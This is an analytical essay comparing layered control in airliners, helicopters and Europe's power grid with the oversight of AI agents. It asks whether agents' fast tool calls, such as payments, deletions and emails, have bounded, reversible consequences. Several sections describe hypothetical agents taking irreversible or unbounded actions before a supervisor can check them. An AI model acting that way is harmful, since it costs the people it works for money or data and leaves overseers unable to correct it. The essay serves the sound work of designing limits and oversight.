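# Are the consequences of fast actions bounded in AI agents, as they are in physical plants?

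## How layered control works, and what the question is

Layered control is the usual way to run a machine that has to react quickly and also pursue a long-term goal. Engineers split the work between fast automatic controllers, which make small corrections many times a second, and slower ones, automatic or human, which set the fast ones' targets and limits. Aircraft, power grids and factories run this way. The arrangement is safe only if the total effect of everything a fast controller can do before a slower one intervenes stays under a known limit, a condition called bounded consequences.

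Companies now run AI programs that delete databases, pay bills and send messages within seconds, and several proposals for supervising these programs borrow the layered design used in physical plants. How much of that design applies to AI programs depends on whether the consequences of their fast actions are also bounded, which is an open question.

### An airliner in three loops

Feedback means measuring a quantity, comparing it with its target, acting to shrink the difference, and measuring again. When a gust lifts the left wing of a cruising airliner, gyroscopes measure the roll, a computer calculates how far to move the ailerons (the hinged wing panels that roll the aircraft), the ailerons move, and the gyroscopes measure again. This cycle is the inner loop. *Investigation, Development, and Application of Optimal Output Feedback Theory* (Broussard and Halyo, 1984) describes one for a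 Boeing 737 that NASA used for research. It runs 20 times a second, so an aircraft rolling at five degrees a second turns only a quarter of a degree between readings. If one adjustment is slightly off, the next corrects the remaining error a twentieth of a second later.

An outer loop sits above the inner loop. In the same design, it runs either 5 or 20 times a second and handles slower quantities such as heading, altitude and position along a path. *Application and Flight Test of Linearizing Transformations Using Measurement Feedback* (Antoniewicz, Duke and Menon, 1991) likens the outer loop's output to a pilot's stick, pedal and throttle movements. The inner loop turns that output into positions of the ailerons and other control surfaces. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the same nesting on airliners that have computers between the sidestick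 and the wing. The pilot or autopilot sends commands to the flight control computers, which work out the deflections of the control surfaces.

A pilot who wants to fly due west dials in a heading of 270 degrees. The autopilot compares that with the current heading, chooses which way to turn and how steeply to bank, usually 30 degrees or less, and holds the new heading for as long as the pilot leaves it engaged. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns that it will do so "until fuel starvation", because in this mode the autopilot ignores any route the pilot has programmed. The crew decide whether flying west makes sense, since they choose the destination and reconsider it over hours.

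Engineers speak of timescale separation when each layer is so much slower than the one below that the lower layer settles before the upper one acts again. Antoniewicz and colleagues put the working range of an aircraft's inner loop at 1 to 30 radians per second and that of the outer loop at 0.1 to 3. The inner loop therefore handles motions that take between a fifth of a second and six seconds per cycle, and the outer loop handles motions that take between two seconds and a minute. The outer loop is about ten times slower, but the ranges overlap, so the two loops are only partly separated. The separation between the inner loop and the crew is much larger. If the crew changes heading every ten minutes, the inner loop can make 12,000 corrections between changes.

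Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, find the same pattern in robots, power grids, the internet and human movement. In their model, a decision-making layer at the top sets goals and runs slowest, a middle layer plans trajectories, and a feedback layer at the bottom runs computations that are "simple, fast, and rigid", even if designing them took a lot of work. The layers are split because planning a route takes too much computation to repeat twenty times a second, and an unstable aircraft needs corrections before a new plan would be ready.

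Layering also keeps detail away from the upper layers. *Hierarchical Control*, part of artint.info's online textbook on artificial intelligence, counts this as a benefit, since a planner that had to follow every movement of the wheels would never finish planning. It is a benefit only while the hidden detail is harmless. In the textbook's example of a delivery robot, the top layer sends down a target and a limit on how long the layer below may run on its own. Someone had to set that limit, which is 200 steps, and the lower layer must report back when the steps run out, whether or not the robot has arrived.

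### The argument for leaving fast loops alone

The case for letting the fast loops run without anyone checking each correction has three steps:

1. Fast loops make corrections that are small, local and reversible.
2. Errors in those corrections therefore stay small until a slower layer acts.
3. Careful judgement, which is slow and expensive, can therefore be kept for the slow layers.

How soon a controller acts does not by itself determine how much its action changes. On an airliner, fast actions mostly have small effects, because a very heavy object cannot change course much in a twentieth of a second and an aileron only travels so far. Engineers often limit the effects further by restricting a controller's authority, the share of the available control range it can command. But even in a cockpit, a fast action can have a large effect. Moving an engine's fuel switch to cutoff takes about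 a second and shuts down the engine.

The argument depends on corrections being both fast and small. If they come too slowly, the gust rolls the aircraft over, and if they are too large, they do damage before a slower layer can check them.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) warned of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is complete. He also argued that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different timescales work together, whichever is faster. This can be consistent with control engineering, which treats a wide gap in speed as a virtue, because the danger depends on how much can happen before the slower controller acts. For an aircraft's inner loop, the gap is harmless because the properties of the aircraft limit what can happen in that time.

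### AI agents and four questions about their actions

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. Typical examples are running code, calling outside software services and sending messages, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and Anthropic treats tool calls as the building blocks of what an agent does.

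Three kinds of tool call show the difficulty. An agent can deploy code, which gives a program's users a new version; Anthropic's sample of tool calls includes some from agents that deploy patches to live web applications. It can pay an invoice, which moves money into someone else's account. It can email a customer, who may read the message and act on it at once. Each of these calls takes seconds to issue, about as long as asking the agent to read a file, but the effects may last for years.

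Nothing physical, such as a mass or a hinge, ties the effort of a tool call to the size of its effect. A command that deletes one record may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes them all. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore grade an agent's actions by the details passed to the tool as well as by the tool's name. An agent also differs from the airliner because it can decide whom to pay or what to publish every few seconds. Matni and colleagues place discrete decisions of this kind in the top, slowest layer.

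Whether a fast action is safe to leave to a fast loop comes down to four questions:

1. How large is one action?
2. How far does it reach, meaning how many people, machines or records does it affect?
3. Can anyone undo it?
4. How much can many such actions add up to before anyone notices?

An aileron correction is a small movement that affects one aircraft, and the next correction can reverse it. A code deployment, however, may affect every customer a company has.

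Suppose one action can do damage of at most *h*, the controller takes *r* actions a minute, and a slower layer steps in after *T* minutes. If the damage simply adds up, the accumulated total is at most *h* × *r* × *T*. *T* is at least the detection time, which is the time between an action and the moment someone able to correct it notices.

A healthy inner loop stays far below this ceiling because each new reading reveals the last error and the next correction counteracts it. Payments don't offset each other like this. Suppose an agent may pay ten invoices a minute, of up to $1,000 each, and a bookkeeper checks once a day. The agent could pay out $14.4 million between checks without any single payment looking alarming. A limit on the total paid would cap the loss at an amount the bookkeeper chose. If one command can delete everything, however, *h* itself has no ceiling, and checking more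 often does not help.

Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. No single bottle does any harm, but the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Small adjustments can also accumulate in aircraft. The FAA chapter tells pilots not to "help" an engaged autopilot by pushing on the controls, because the autopilot may misread the pressure and keep adjusting the trim, the setting that balances the aircraft, until the trim reaches its limit. The FAA says this has led to a total loss of control and a crash in more than a few cases.

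### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if whoever took it can fully restore the earlier state before anyone else has relied on the change. Renaming a private file is reversible because it can be renamed back. A compensable action can't be exactly undone, but someone can make up for it at a cost. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a booked ticket that the traveller cancels for a fee. An irreversible action, such as telling a secret, is one that nobody can undo or make up for.

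Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed writing a long database job as a sequence of shorter transactions. If the job stopped partway, the database would run compensating transactions to amend the completed part. The idea carries over to agents only where somebody has worked out the compensating step, and an agent's tools often reach people and organisations outside the database.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever acted must already have the power to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet only the first requirement.

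Because of the requirement about outsiders, a reversible action can become irreversible. An agent's edit to a shared document is reversible until a colleague adds a paragraph; after that, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's work. Late detection therefore leaves more actions to undo, and the early ones may no longer be reversible.

Researchers disagree on how to classify some very common actions, such as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Whether a correction helps seems to depend more on the email's contents than on the medium, since it can fix a wrong meeting time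 but not a leaked password.

Opinions also differ on payments. Zhai and colleagues call a settled payment irreversible, but it is compensable in the sense used above if the recipient will refund it, which an honest supplier usually will and a fraudster will not. Any estimate of the share of agent actions that are irreversible depends on how such cases are classified.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly proposes judging an undo in such cases by whether it reverses the consequences of an action, not merely the command. Reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a published release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data it has already copied.

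Reversibility is also separate from severity. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation takes effect. Some irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a customer a note of thanks for an order.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Control theory can prove that errors stay within bounds if a machine satisfies certain assumptions, but it cannot show that a payment system or a mailbox satisfies them. The theory is incomplete even for physical systems. Matni and colleagues write that finding a general method for designing layers that run at different rates is arguably the most important open problem in engineering.

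Design studies of real machines help with a different uncertainty, which is how far physics alone kept fast actions small and how far engineers had to add limits. If engineers had to add most of the limits, the lack of a natural limit on an agent's actions is a weaker objection to layering, because people could add limits there too. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how bounds failed in machines that engineers believed to be safe, but they cover only failures, so they can't show how often bounds fail.

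Estimating rates requires measurements of agents in use, but these measurements don't show how actions accumulate. Anthropic's broadest data, from its public programming interface, consist of single tool calls. The company cannot reconstruct from them how actions combine into longer sequences, and it often cannot tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Incident reports fill some of that gap because they trace one chain of events through to the damage. A single well-documented incident can refute the claim that an agent's fast actions are always small, but it is little evidence of how often they are large.

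In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as whether a colleague has edited a file before the agent's change is rolled back. Waghmare and Sufi chose their recovery tests to check particular claims about undoing, and ran them on synthetic local data. Such tests can show that an undo procedure fails under stated conditions, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

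## What control theory proves about fast loops

The designer of an outer loop usually assumes that the inner loop has already reached its target. For example, someone designing an autopilot's heading control assumes that an aircraft commanded to bank 20 degrees is already at 20 degrees. Singular perturbation theory, the mathematics of systems with a fast part and a slow part, gives conditions under which this shortcut is accurate. The result would apply to an AI agent's actions only if they met the same conditions.

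### When a designer can ignore the fast part

Call the slow quantity *x* and the fast one *z*. For the autopilot, *x* is the heading and *z* is the bank angle. Banasiak (2019), in *A note on the Tikhonov theorem on an infinite interval*, describes such systems with a pair of equations of this form:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *z*)

*ε* *z*′ = *g*(*x*, *z*)

A prime means a rate of change, and *f* and *g* stand for whatever rules the system follows. The small positive number *ε* sets the gap in speed. With *ε* = 0.01, *z* changes a hundred times as fast as it would with *ε* = 1.

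The shortcut takes three steps:

1. Hold *x* still and solve *g*(*x*, *z*) = 0. This gives the value at which the fast part stops changing.
2. Check that the fast part moves to that value from wherever it starts, and returns to it after a small push, for every *x* that matters.
3. Put that value into the slow equation, which then contains only *x*.

Tikhonov's theorem states that if the first two steps succeed, the shortened equation gives nearly the right *x* over any fixed stretch of time. For smooth systems the error is at most *C* × *ε*, where *C* depends on the system and the length of the stretch, so making the inner loop ten times faster makes the bound ten times smaller. The same bound applies to *z* after a brief initial period in which *z* settles.

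The error can shrink more slowly than this. *Closeness of Solutions for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Averaging* (2018) covers a broader class of systems, in which the fast part may not settle at a single value, so the analysis uses its average effect instead. The error for these systems is of order √*ε*, so making the inner loop ten times faster reduces the error only about threefold.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. If the fast part runs away instead of settling, a smaller *ε* makes it run away faster. The theorem also requires the fast part to start in the right basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to a given resting place. For example, a ball released near a ridge rolls into a different valley depending on which side it starts.

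The theorem also covers only a limited time. Banasiak illustrates this with a model in which prey move quickly between a grazing ground and a refuge, while predators hunt only on the grazing ground. Replacing the quick movements with their settled result gives a simplified model in which the two populations cycle indefinitely, whereas the cycles die out in the full model. With *ε* = 0.05, the simplified model follows the full one well at first and then loses accuracy. Banasiak proves that the simplified model stays accurate indefinitely if small errors in the slow part also die away exponentially, so this kind of long-run guarantee needs both the fast and slow parts to settle.

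An accurate prediction doesn't by itself keep a machine safe, meaning that it never leaves a permitted region. *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) extends the theory to safety. In one example, a robot arm with two joints must avoid five round obstacles. The controller limits how quickly the arm may approach an obstacle, and it calculates as if the current in the motors responded instantly. Because the current actually lags slightly, the controller also keeps a margin. The theorem states that the arm stays safe if *ε* is below some threshold and the current starts close enough to its resting value. In the proof, this threshold shrinks to zero along with the margin, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a controller with no margin, however fast the motors are.

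Di Gregorio and colleagues simulated the arm with ten values of motor inductance, which slows changes in the current. The same controller kept the arm within its safety limits at the lower values but not at the higher ones, although only the gap in speed between the motors and the arm had changed.

The definition of safety covers only the slow part. A spike in the motor current counts as a problem only if it moves the arm somewhere it should not go. This is reasonable for a motor but a poor fit for an agent that makes payments, because the agent's fast action itself does the harm.

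### Turning a tracking error into a margin

Layered control uses a related guarantee, which bounds how far the machine can stray from the plan. With that bound, the planner doesn't need to track what the inner loop is doing.

Matni and colleagues illustrate this with a small wheeled robot in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The robot has to visit a circle in the middle and then the upper right corner. A decision layer divides the square into a 14-by-14 grid and chooses which cells to cross. A planner draws a smooth path through them, and a feedback layer steers the robot along the path. If the robot can stray from the path by at most 0.05 in each direction, the planner can keep it inside the square by keeping the path between −0.95 and 0.95.

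The margin limits where the planner can aim. The target corner covers positions from 0.9 to 1 in each direction, so a planner that had to guarantee both reaching the corner and staying inside the square could aim only at (0.95, 0.95). If the possible error were 0.06 instead of 0.05, no point would guarantee both.

Matni and colleagues assume the figure of 0.05 rather than derive it from the robot's controller, and they point out that tracking controllers of this kind typically lack error guarantees.

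Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, prove such a guarantee for linear machines, whose response is proportional to their inputs. Their planner works with a simplified model of the machine. They define a number that measures the mismatch between the model and the real machine and is never smaller than the distance between the planned and actual positions. Their controller makes this number shrink whenever it exceeds *γ* times the planner's current command, where *γ* is a constant that they calculate from the machine and the controller. If the machine starts exactly on plan, the error can therefore never exceed

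*e* = *γ* × (the largest command the planner may give).

The planner then tightens its position limits by *e*. It must also reserve some of the machine's control range for the feedback layer's corrections.

In a case study by Stamouli and colleagues, a simulated robot drives through a maze whose corridors are at least 0.75 wide. The planner issues one command a second. When the feedback layer corrects the robot's course twice a second, the error bound is 0.23, which leaves a lane 0.29 wide down the middle of the narrowest corridor. When it corrects only once a second, the bound rises to 0.83, and no safe path exists. Correcting more than twice a second tightens the bound further but also reduces the largest command the planner can give. The researchers attribute this to their method of computing the controller, which optimized only for a small error.

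The proof assumes that the controller can measure the robot's state directly and that nothing disturbs the robot. It guarantees the position limits only at the moments when the planner acts, which is once a second in the maze. In simulation, the robot also stayed clear of the walls between those moments.

### Effects that fade and effects that stay

A short example shows how much these guarantees owe to the machine itself. Let *x* be the size of some disturbance, starting at zero, and let a fast controller push on it with a force *u* that never exceeds *U* in either direction:

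*x*′ = −*a* *x* + *u*

The damping *a* pulls *x* back towards zero. After *t* seconds of pushing, *x* can be at most (*U*/*a*) × (1 − e^(−*at*)), which never exceeds *U*/*a*.

If *a* = 0.5 per second and *U* = 1, the ceiling is 2, even if a faulty controller pushes at full force for a year. Six seconds after it stops, e^(−3), or about 5%, of the effect remains, so a disturbance of 2 has fallen to 0.1.

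When *a* = 0, the equation becomes *x*′ = *u*, and *x* is the running total of all the pushes. After 100 seconds at full force, *x* is 100, and it stays at 100 when the pushing stops.

The two cases differ most when a supervisor checks late. With damping, the disturbance is still at most 2 after a week, while without it the worst case grows in proportion to the detection time. The invoice example above is the undamped case, with a ceiling of *h* × *r* × *T* on the agent's accumulated damage.

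A ceiling also has to be low enough. If something breaks when *x* reaches 1.5, it is no comfort that *x* cannot exceed 2.

Real machines are usually damped in only some respects. When an airliner's ailerons return to neutral, air resistance soon stops the roll, but the autopilot has to turn the aircraft back to its old heading. Stamouli and colleagues model the robot in the maze with no damping, so if its controller switched off, it would coast until it hit a wall. Its errors stay small because the controller keeps measuring them and pushing the other way.

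Feedback can therefore replace damping, but it has to act in time. Di Gregorio and colleagues simulated the plant *x*′ = *u* and required *x* to stay between 0 and 10. It started at 4, and the desired command pushed it down at 3 units a second, which would have taken it below zero in about 1.3 seconds. A safety filter computed the nearest safe command, but the calculation took time to settle. *x* stayed within its limits only when the calculation ran fast enough.

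A ledger, an inbox and a deleted file are all undamped. A wrong payment stays on the ledger until somebody reverses it, and a message stays in the inbox until somebody deletes it. Some quantities can only increase, such as the number of people who have read a leaked password. For these, *u* can never be negative, so feedback can stop the total from growing but can't reduce it. A bound has to come from a cumulative limit or from preventing the action.

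### Four assumptions and a tool call

The proofs about fast loops assume that the controller knows the state, the state changes continuously, the input has a limit, and the plant settles.

An agent can sometimes determine the state more easily than a robot can. A query can return the exact contents of a database, whereas a gyroscope always has some error. But the agent often can't observe the facts that matter after a tool call. It may not be able to find out who has read an email, or whether a supplier has already shipped goods that the agent ordered by mistake.

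The assumption of continuous change is much harder to grant for AI agents. The theorem of Di Gregorio and colleagues requires that a small change in the state or the command alter the system's rates of change by at most a fixed multiple of its size. For example, a slightly larger aileron movement should roll the aircraft only slightly faster. But a small change in a tool call can have a disproportionately large effect, and a deletion happens in a single jump. Control theorists have methods for systems that jump, but these require a bound on the damage each jump can do, and an unrestricted tool call has no such bound.

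The limit on input is the easiest assumption for people to satisfy. A payment service has no physical stop like an aileron's, but it can exactly enforce a maximum payment if somebody programs one in. The total also needs a limit, because the ledger is undamped, meaning that earlier payments don't fade and even small ones add up.

A system can settle in the wrong state. A database from which an agent has deleted everything is settled, since nothing in it changes any more. In the picture of the ball and the valleys, the tool call has pushed the ball over the ridge into the next valley. Tikhonov's theorem excludes this case by requiring the fast part to start in the right basin of attraction. A single command can move a database out of its basin, which a gust rarely does to an airliner.

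A tracking guarantee also needs a measure of the distance between what was planned and what happened. For a robot, this is its distance from the planned path. If an agent was supposed to archive a customer's file but published it instead, there is no obvious way to measure the size of the error, so a planner can't calculate how much to tighten its limits.

The theorems remain valid, but they do not apply to agents until someone supplies the missing bounds. For some actions, the most important of these would be a way to restore the earlier state.

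### Irreversibility as lost reachability

Researchers have defined irreversibility precisely. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop learning agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room or deleting files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. They built a graded measure on earlier work on safe exploration, by Moldovan and Abbeel among others, which required an agent to keep its starting state reachable.

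In its simplest form, the reachability of state *y* from state *x* is the probability that the agent ever gets from *x* to *y* if it acts to maximize that probability. An action is irreversible in this sense if it makes the earlier state unreachable. A damped plant returns almost to its earlier state if the agent just waits, and the plant *x*′ = *u* returns if the agent pushes the other way for long enough. But once a password has leaked, the agent can't get back to a state in which nobody has read it.

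This definition is strict enough to count many compensable actions as irreversible. In one test environment, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or to the side. Even pushing the box to the side counts as irreversible, because after pushing it back, the agent is on the opposite side of the box from where it started.

Plain unreachability also doesn't measure the size of the damage. Once the earlier state can't be reached, the score is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than if the agent had done nothing, averaged over all states. Pushing the box into the corner now scores worse than pushing it to the side, because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

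Relative reachability improves the ranking, but it is a weak measure of damage because it averages over states and treats all lost possibilities as equally valuable. Suppose a room holds ten vases, which the agent can break but not mend. While all are intact, the agent can reach all 1,024 combinations of broken and unbroken vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of these, for a score of 0.5. Breaking three scores 0.875 and breaking all ten scores 0.999, so the last seven vases add only about 0.12. By the same arithmetic, an agent that permanently deleted ten customer records would score almost the same as one that deleted ten thousand.

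The paper is more helpful on timing. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase falls off the end, the agent may be doing something else. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing two futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and one in which it skips that action. In both, the agent does nothing afterward. An email scheduled for tomorrow morning should be assessed the same way, because a supervisor who checks only the present state will see no harm until it is too late to stop the message.

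People can also make an earlier state reachable, for instance by backing up a file before an agent can delete it. Experiments are needed to determine whether undo tools for agents restore the earlier state.

### A stability theorem for agents

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) proves stability theorems for physical plants that an AI agent helps to control. Stability here means the plant returns to its target after a disturbance. Depending on its authority, the agent may adjust the controller's settings, switch between controllers, rearrange the workflow that connects sensors, planners and controllers, or revise the goal.

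Each of these powers can be harmless when used alone. But an agent that always switches to whichever controller looks best at the moment can destabilise a plant even if every one of the controllers is stable, because it may switch too often while the settings are still adapting. Eslami and Yu express the remedy as a budget. Let *γ* be the rate at which errors die away if the agent leaves everything alone. The plant is stable if

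*γ* > adaptation cost + redesign cost + delay cost + switching cost + reconfiguration cost.

The error can grow faster when the agent changes things more quickly or takes longer to act. Switching, for instance, can add up to ln(*ν*)/*τ* to the error's exponential growth rate, where *ν* is the largest factor by which one switch can multiply the measured error and *τ* is the average time between switches.

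In one simulation, *γ* was 0.609 per second. Subtracting 0.120 for adaptation, 0.075 for delay and 0.197 for switching every four seconds left 0.217, and the plant settled. In another run, the agent adapted much faster, switched every 0.4 seconds and acted with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The amounts to subtract then totaled 5.271, and the plant's state grew without limit.

In this example, delay used up the budget at 2.5 units per second. A delay of a quarter of a second would have used all of it, so a language model that needed several seconds to answer could not have met the condition. The plant could still have been stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the bounds in their theorems may be hard to verify for decision processes that involve large language models.

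The budget is a useful result about how often an agent may interfere with a controller, but it barely covers tool calls that act on the outside world. In the model, tools supply predictions, plans and retrieved information, which reach the controller after a delay. No term in the equations represents a tool that spends money or deletes a file. Suppose an agent keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees and can also order fuel. The theorem might guarantee that the temperature returns to 20 degrees after a cold night, but that guarantee would hold however many times the agent ordered fuel.

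Adding the money spent on fuel to the plant's variables would not solve this, because the theorem would no longer apply. It assumes that the plant's errors shrink at a steady rate while the agent leaves its settings alone, and money already spent does not shrink. In the linear version of the model, even the agent's memory has to fade once new inputs stop.

The general theorem, which contains the full budget, has the same difficulty with its own variables. It requires an error measure that is at least proportional to the squared size of everything in the model, including the controller's settings, and that keeps shrinking while those settings stay fixed. As written, these requirements are compatible only when the settings are zero, because any other fixed settings give the measure a positive minimum. A measure that left out the settings would avoid the contradiction. Eslami and Yu's simpler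 theorem, which covers only adaptation and switching, already uses such a measure.

A stability proof covers only the variables in the model. Those variables can be stable while irreversible effects accumulate elsewhere, and the proof does not show whether an important variable was left out.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, favour an arrangement that avoids part of the problem. The language model chooses targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a proven guarantee runs the fast loop. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a certain size. If the controller can tolerate disturbances of that size, the plant should stay near its target. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" and regard the shortage of formal stability proofs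 as the field's central open problem.

Whether the template is sound depends on what bounds the mistakes. If the language model can only choose a thermostat setting between 18 and 24 degrees, its worst possible error is six degrees, however badly it reasons. An agent that can run any command on a company's server has no such limit on its errors.

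## How engineers limit what a fast loop can do

Mass and air resistance help keep physical machines safe, but engineers also limit how far a fast controller can move things. The design documents for two helicopters and for Europe's power grid explain how engineers chose those limits. A tight limit reduces the harm a faulty controller can do, but it also reduces how much a working controller can help.

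### Fast and slow actuators on the EH101

The autostabiliser on the EH101, a British-Italian helicopter, is the inner loop that keeps the aircraft steady. It moves the controls through two sets of actuators. *An Evaluation of a Simple PID Controller Designed Using Optimal Control Theory*, by Fenton, Rawnsley and colleagues, describes how the work is split between them. Fast actuators with limited authority counter disturbances such as gusts, while slow actuators with full authority retrim the aircraft by shifting the resting position of the controls.

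No actuator is therefore both fast and able to use the whole control range. A fault can quickly drive a fast actuator to its limit, but that limit covers only part of the range. A fault can drive a slow actuator through the whole range, but the pilot has time to notice.

The controller divides its calculations along similar lines. It responds to the present error, to how quickly the error is changing, and to the error that has built up over time. The first two responses drive the fast actuators, while the built-up error mainly drives the slow ones. If the helicopter gradually becomes nose-heavy as it burns fuel, the fast actuators hold the nose up at first. The slow ones then take over, so the fast ones can return to the middle of their travel, where they have room to respond to the next gust in either direction.

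The EH101 has other protections besides limited travel. Each flight control computer has processors of two different makes, and two teams in different places wrote the software, so one mistake is less likely to disable everything. According to Fenton and colleagues, only 15% of the processing capacity goes to calculating control movements, and most of the rest goes to finding failures and working around them.

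### How much authority the UH-1 needed

Honeywell's *Development and Flight Test of an Advanced Hydrofluidic Stabilization System* (1976) shows how engineers chose numerical limits on the authority of fast actuators. The company built the system for the US Army's UH-1 helicopter, with one fast actuator each for roll, pitch and yaw (turning the nose left or right). These actuators steadied the helicopter and also did slower jobs, such as holding a heading. To set the actuators' limits, the engineers considered how much movement normal flight required, what a fault would do, and what would happen if a healthy actuator ran out of travel.

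For roll, the plate that controls the angle of the rotor blades can tilt 10 degrees either way. The engineers calculated that the actuator would need 0.75 degrees for a turn, 0.80 for a sideways gust of 20 feet per second, and 0.10 for the jolt when the system is switched on. They combined these by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.10 degrees, compared with 1.65 from simple addition. This method assumes that the three rarely peak together. Another 0.24 degrees for imperfect components brought the total to 1.34, or 13.4% of the control range. The same calculation gave 13.8% for pitch and 11.2% for yaw.

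The engineers then simulated a fault that drove an actuator to its limit at full speed. They compared 15% authority with the authority of the actuators they eventually installed. The rates below are for a hovering helicopter one second after the fault.

| Axis | Authority needed in normal flight | Rate with 15% authority | Authority installed | Rate with installed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
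| Roll | 13.4% | 18.0 degrees per second | 25% | 30.0 degrees per second |
| Pitch | 13.8% | 10.7 degrees per second | 18.2% | 13.0 degrees per second |
| Yaw | 11.2% | 17.0 degrees per second | 19.3% | 21.9 degrees per second |

The rates a fault produces rise in proportion to authority. Forward speed makes a fault less severe. At 80 knots, the fault with 15% authority produced a roll rate of 13.5 degrees per second and a yaw rate of only 7. The engineers compared the simulation with earlier flight tests in which a pilot had moved the stick by an equivalent amount. The results nearly matched, and where they differed, the real helicopter generally turned more slowly.

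Too little authority also has drawbacks. In another simulation, the engineers cut authority to 10%, less than they estimated normal flight needed. Only fairly large disturbances drove the actuators to their limits. When one did, the helicopter behaved as if it had no stabilisation, except that its peak rate was lower because the actuator was still pushing at its limit. The engineers saw no serious loss of performance as long as the actuators were at their limits only briefly, and they recommended at least 15% authority for all three axes.

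Limiting the actuators to 10% authority would have cut the roll rate after a fault to about 12 degrees per second, but it would have left the pitch actuator little room to respond to gusts. That actuator also had to hold steady offsets caused by fuel use, changes in airspeed and imperfect components, which alone took up 7.7% of the control range. Splitting the work between fast and slow actuators allows a tighter limit on the fast ones. If slow actuators had held the steady offsets, as on the EH101, the fast pitch actuator would have needed only about 6% authority.

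The limit on the actuators' authority was deliberate, but looser than it could have been. Honeywell's recommendation was only a minimum, and the company used actuators that were available from an earlier programme. As a result, the roll actuator had nearly twice the authority that normal flight needed, and a fault in hover would have rolled the helicopter two-thirds faster than with 15% authority.

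Honeywell also limited the bank angle that the outer loop could command. To reach a new heading, the system commanded 0.4 degrees of bank for each degree of heading error, up to a maximum of about 15 degrees. In a test at 60 knots with a 45-degree heading change, raising the maximum to 20 degrees cut the response time for a left turn from 18.5 seconds to 12 and raised the peak roll rate from 2.8 to 6 degrees per second.

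### Why the pilot still has to react

Limited authority restricts how fast a faulty actuator rolls the helicopter, but not how far, because the earlier equation has damping on the roll rate and none on the bank angle. With 15% authority, the helicopter banks less than 18 degrees in the first second. If the pilot did nothing and the roll rate stayed at its peak, the helicopter would be on its side in about five seconds, or in about three with 25% authority. The limit therefore keeps the consequences bounded only if the pilot reacts in time.

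The limit also makes it easier for the pilot to react. The actuator's movement adds to the pilot's own, so a pilot can cancel a 15% fault by moving the stick the same amount the other way, and still have most of the stick's travel left. To test whether a pilot could override the system, Honeywell sent step commands to the outer loops in hover, where those loops were not meant to work. The pilot regained control every time.

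US rule 14 CFR 29.672, *Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems* (1984), legally requires this kind of recovery. It applies to large helicopters that need automatic stabilisation to meet the official standards for handling in flight. The pilot must get a clear warning of any failure that would be dangerous to miss. The pilot must also be able to start counteracting the failure by moving the controls in the normal direction, without exceptional skill or strength, and to switch the failed system off. After any single failure, the helicopter must still be safely controllable at every approved speed and altitude, and stable enough to fly on and land.

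The rule lets designers give an actuator any percentage of authority, provided that an ordinary pilot can cope when it fails. This seems right, because a safe percentage depends on how quickly the aircraft responds and how quickly someone can take over. Similarly, a safe spending limit for an agent depends on how soon someone checks its payments.

### Reserves on the European power grid

Continental Europe's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). If a power station fails, consumption exceeds generation and the frequency falls. The heavy rotating parts of generators slow the fall but can't stop it, so grid operators keep several kinds of reserve power.

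The frequency containment reserve acts first. It responds automatically within seconds and comes from sources such as hydroelectric plants, batteries and consumers who can change their demand, according to ACER (2026), the EU's agency for energy regulators. The *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, gives a typical activation time of 30 seconds. This reserve stops the frequency from falling further but leaves it below 50 hertz.

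Slower reserves then bring the frequency back and free the fast reserve for the next failure. The grid operators' *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019, December 2025 version) requires the automatic controller for this second stage to update at least every five seconds. The controller typically corrects a lasting imbalance over a minute or more. Operators can also call on a manual reserve, which must be fully active within 15 minutes.

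The fast reserve depends on this relief because some of its providers, especially batteries, soon run out of energy, much as a fast actuator on a helicopter runs out of travel. In July 2026, national regulators asked ACER to decide how long such providers must be able to keep responding, and the agency planned to decide within six months.

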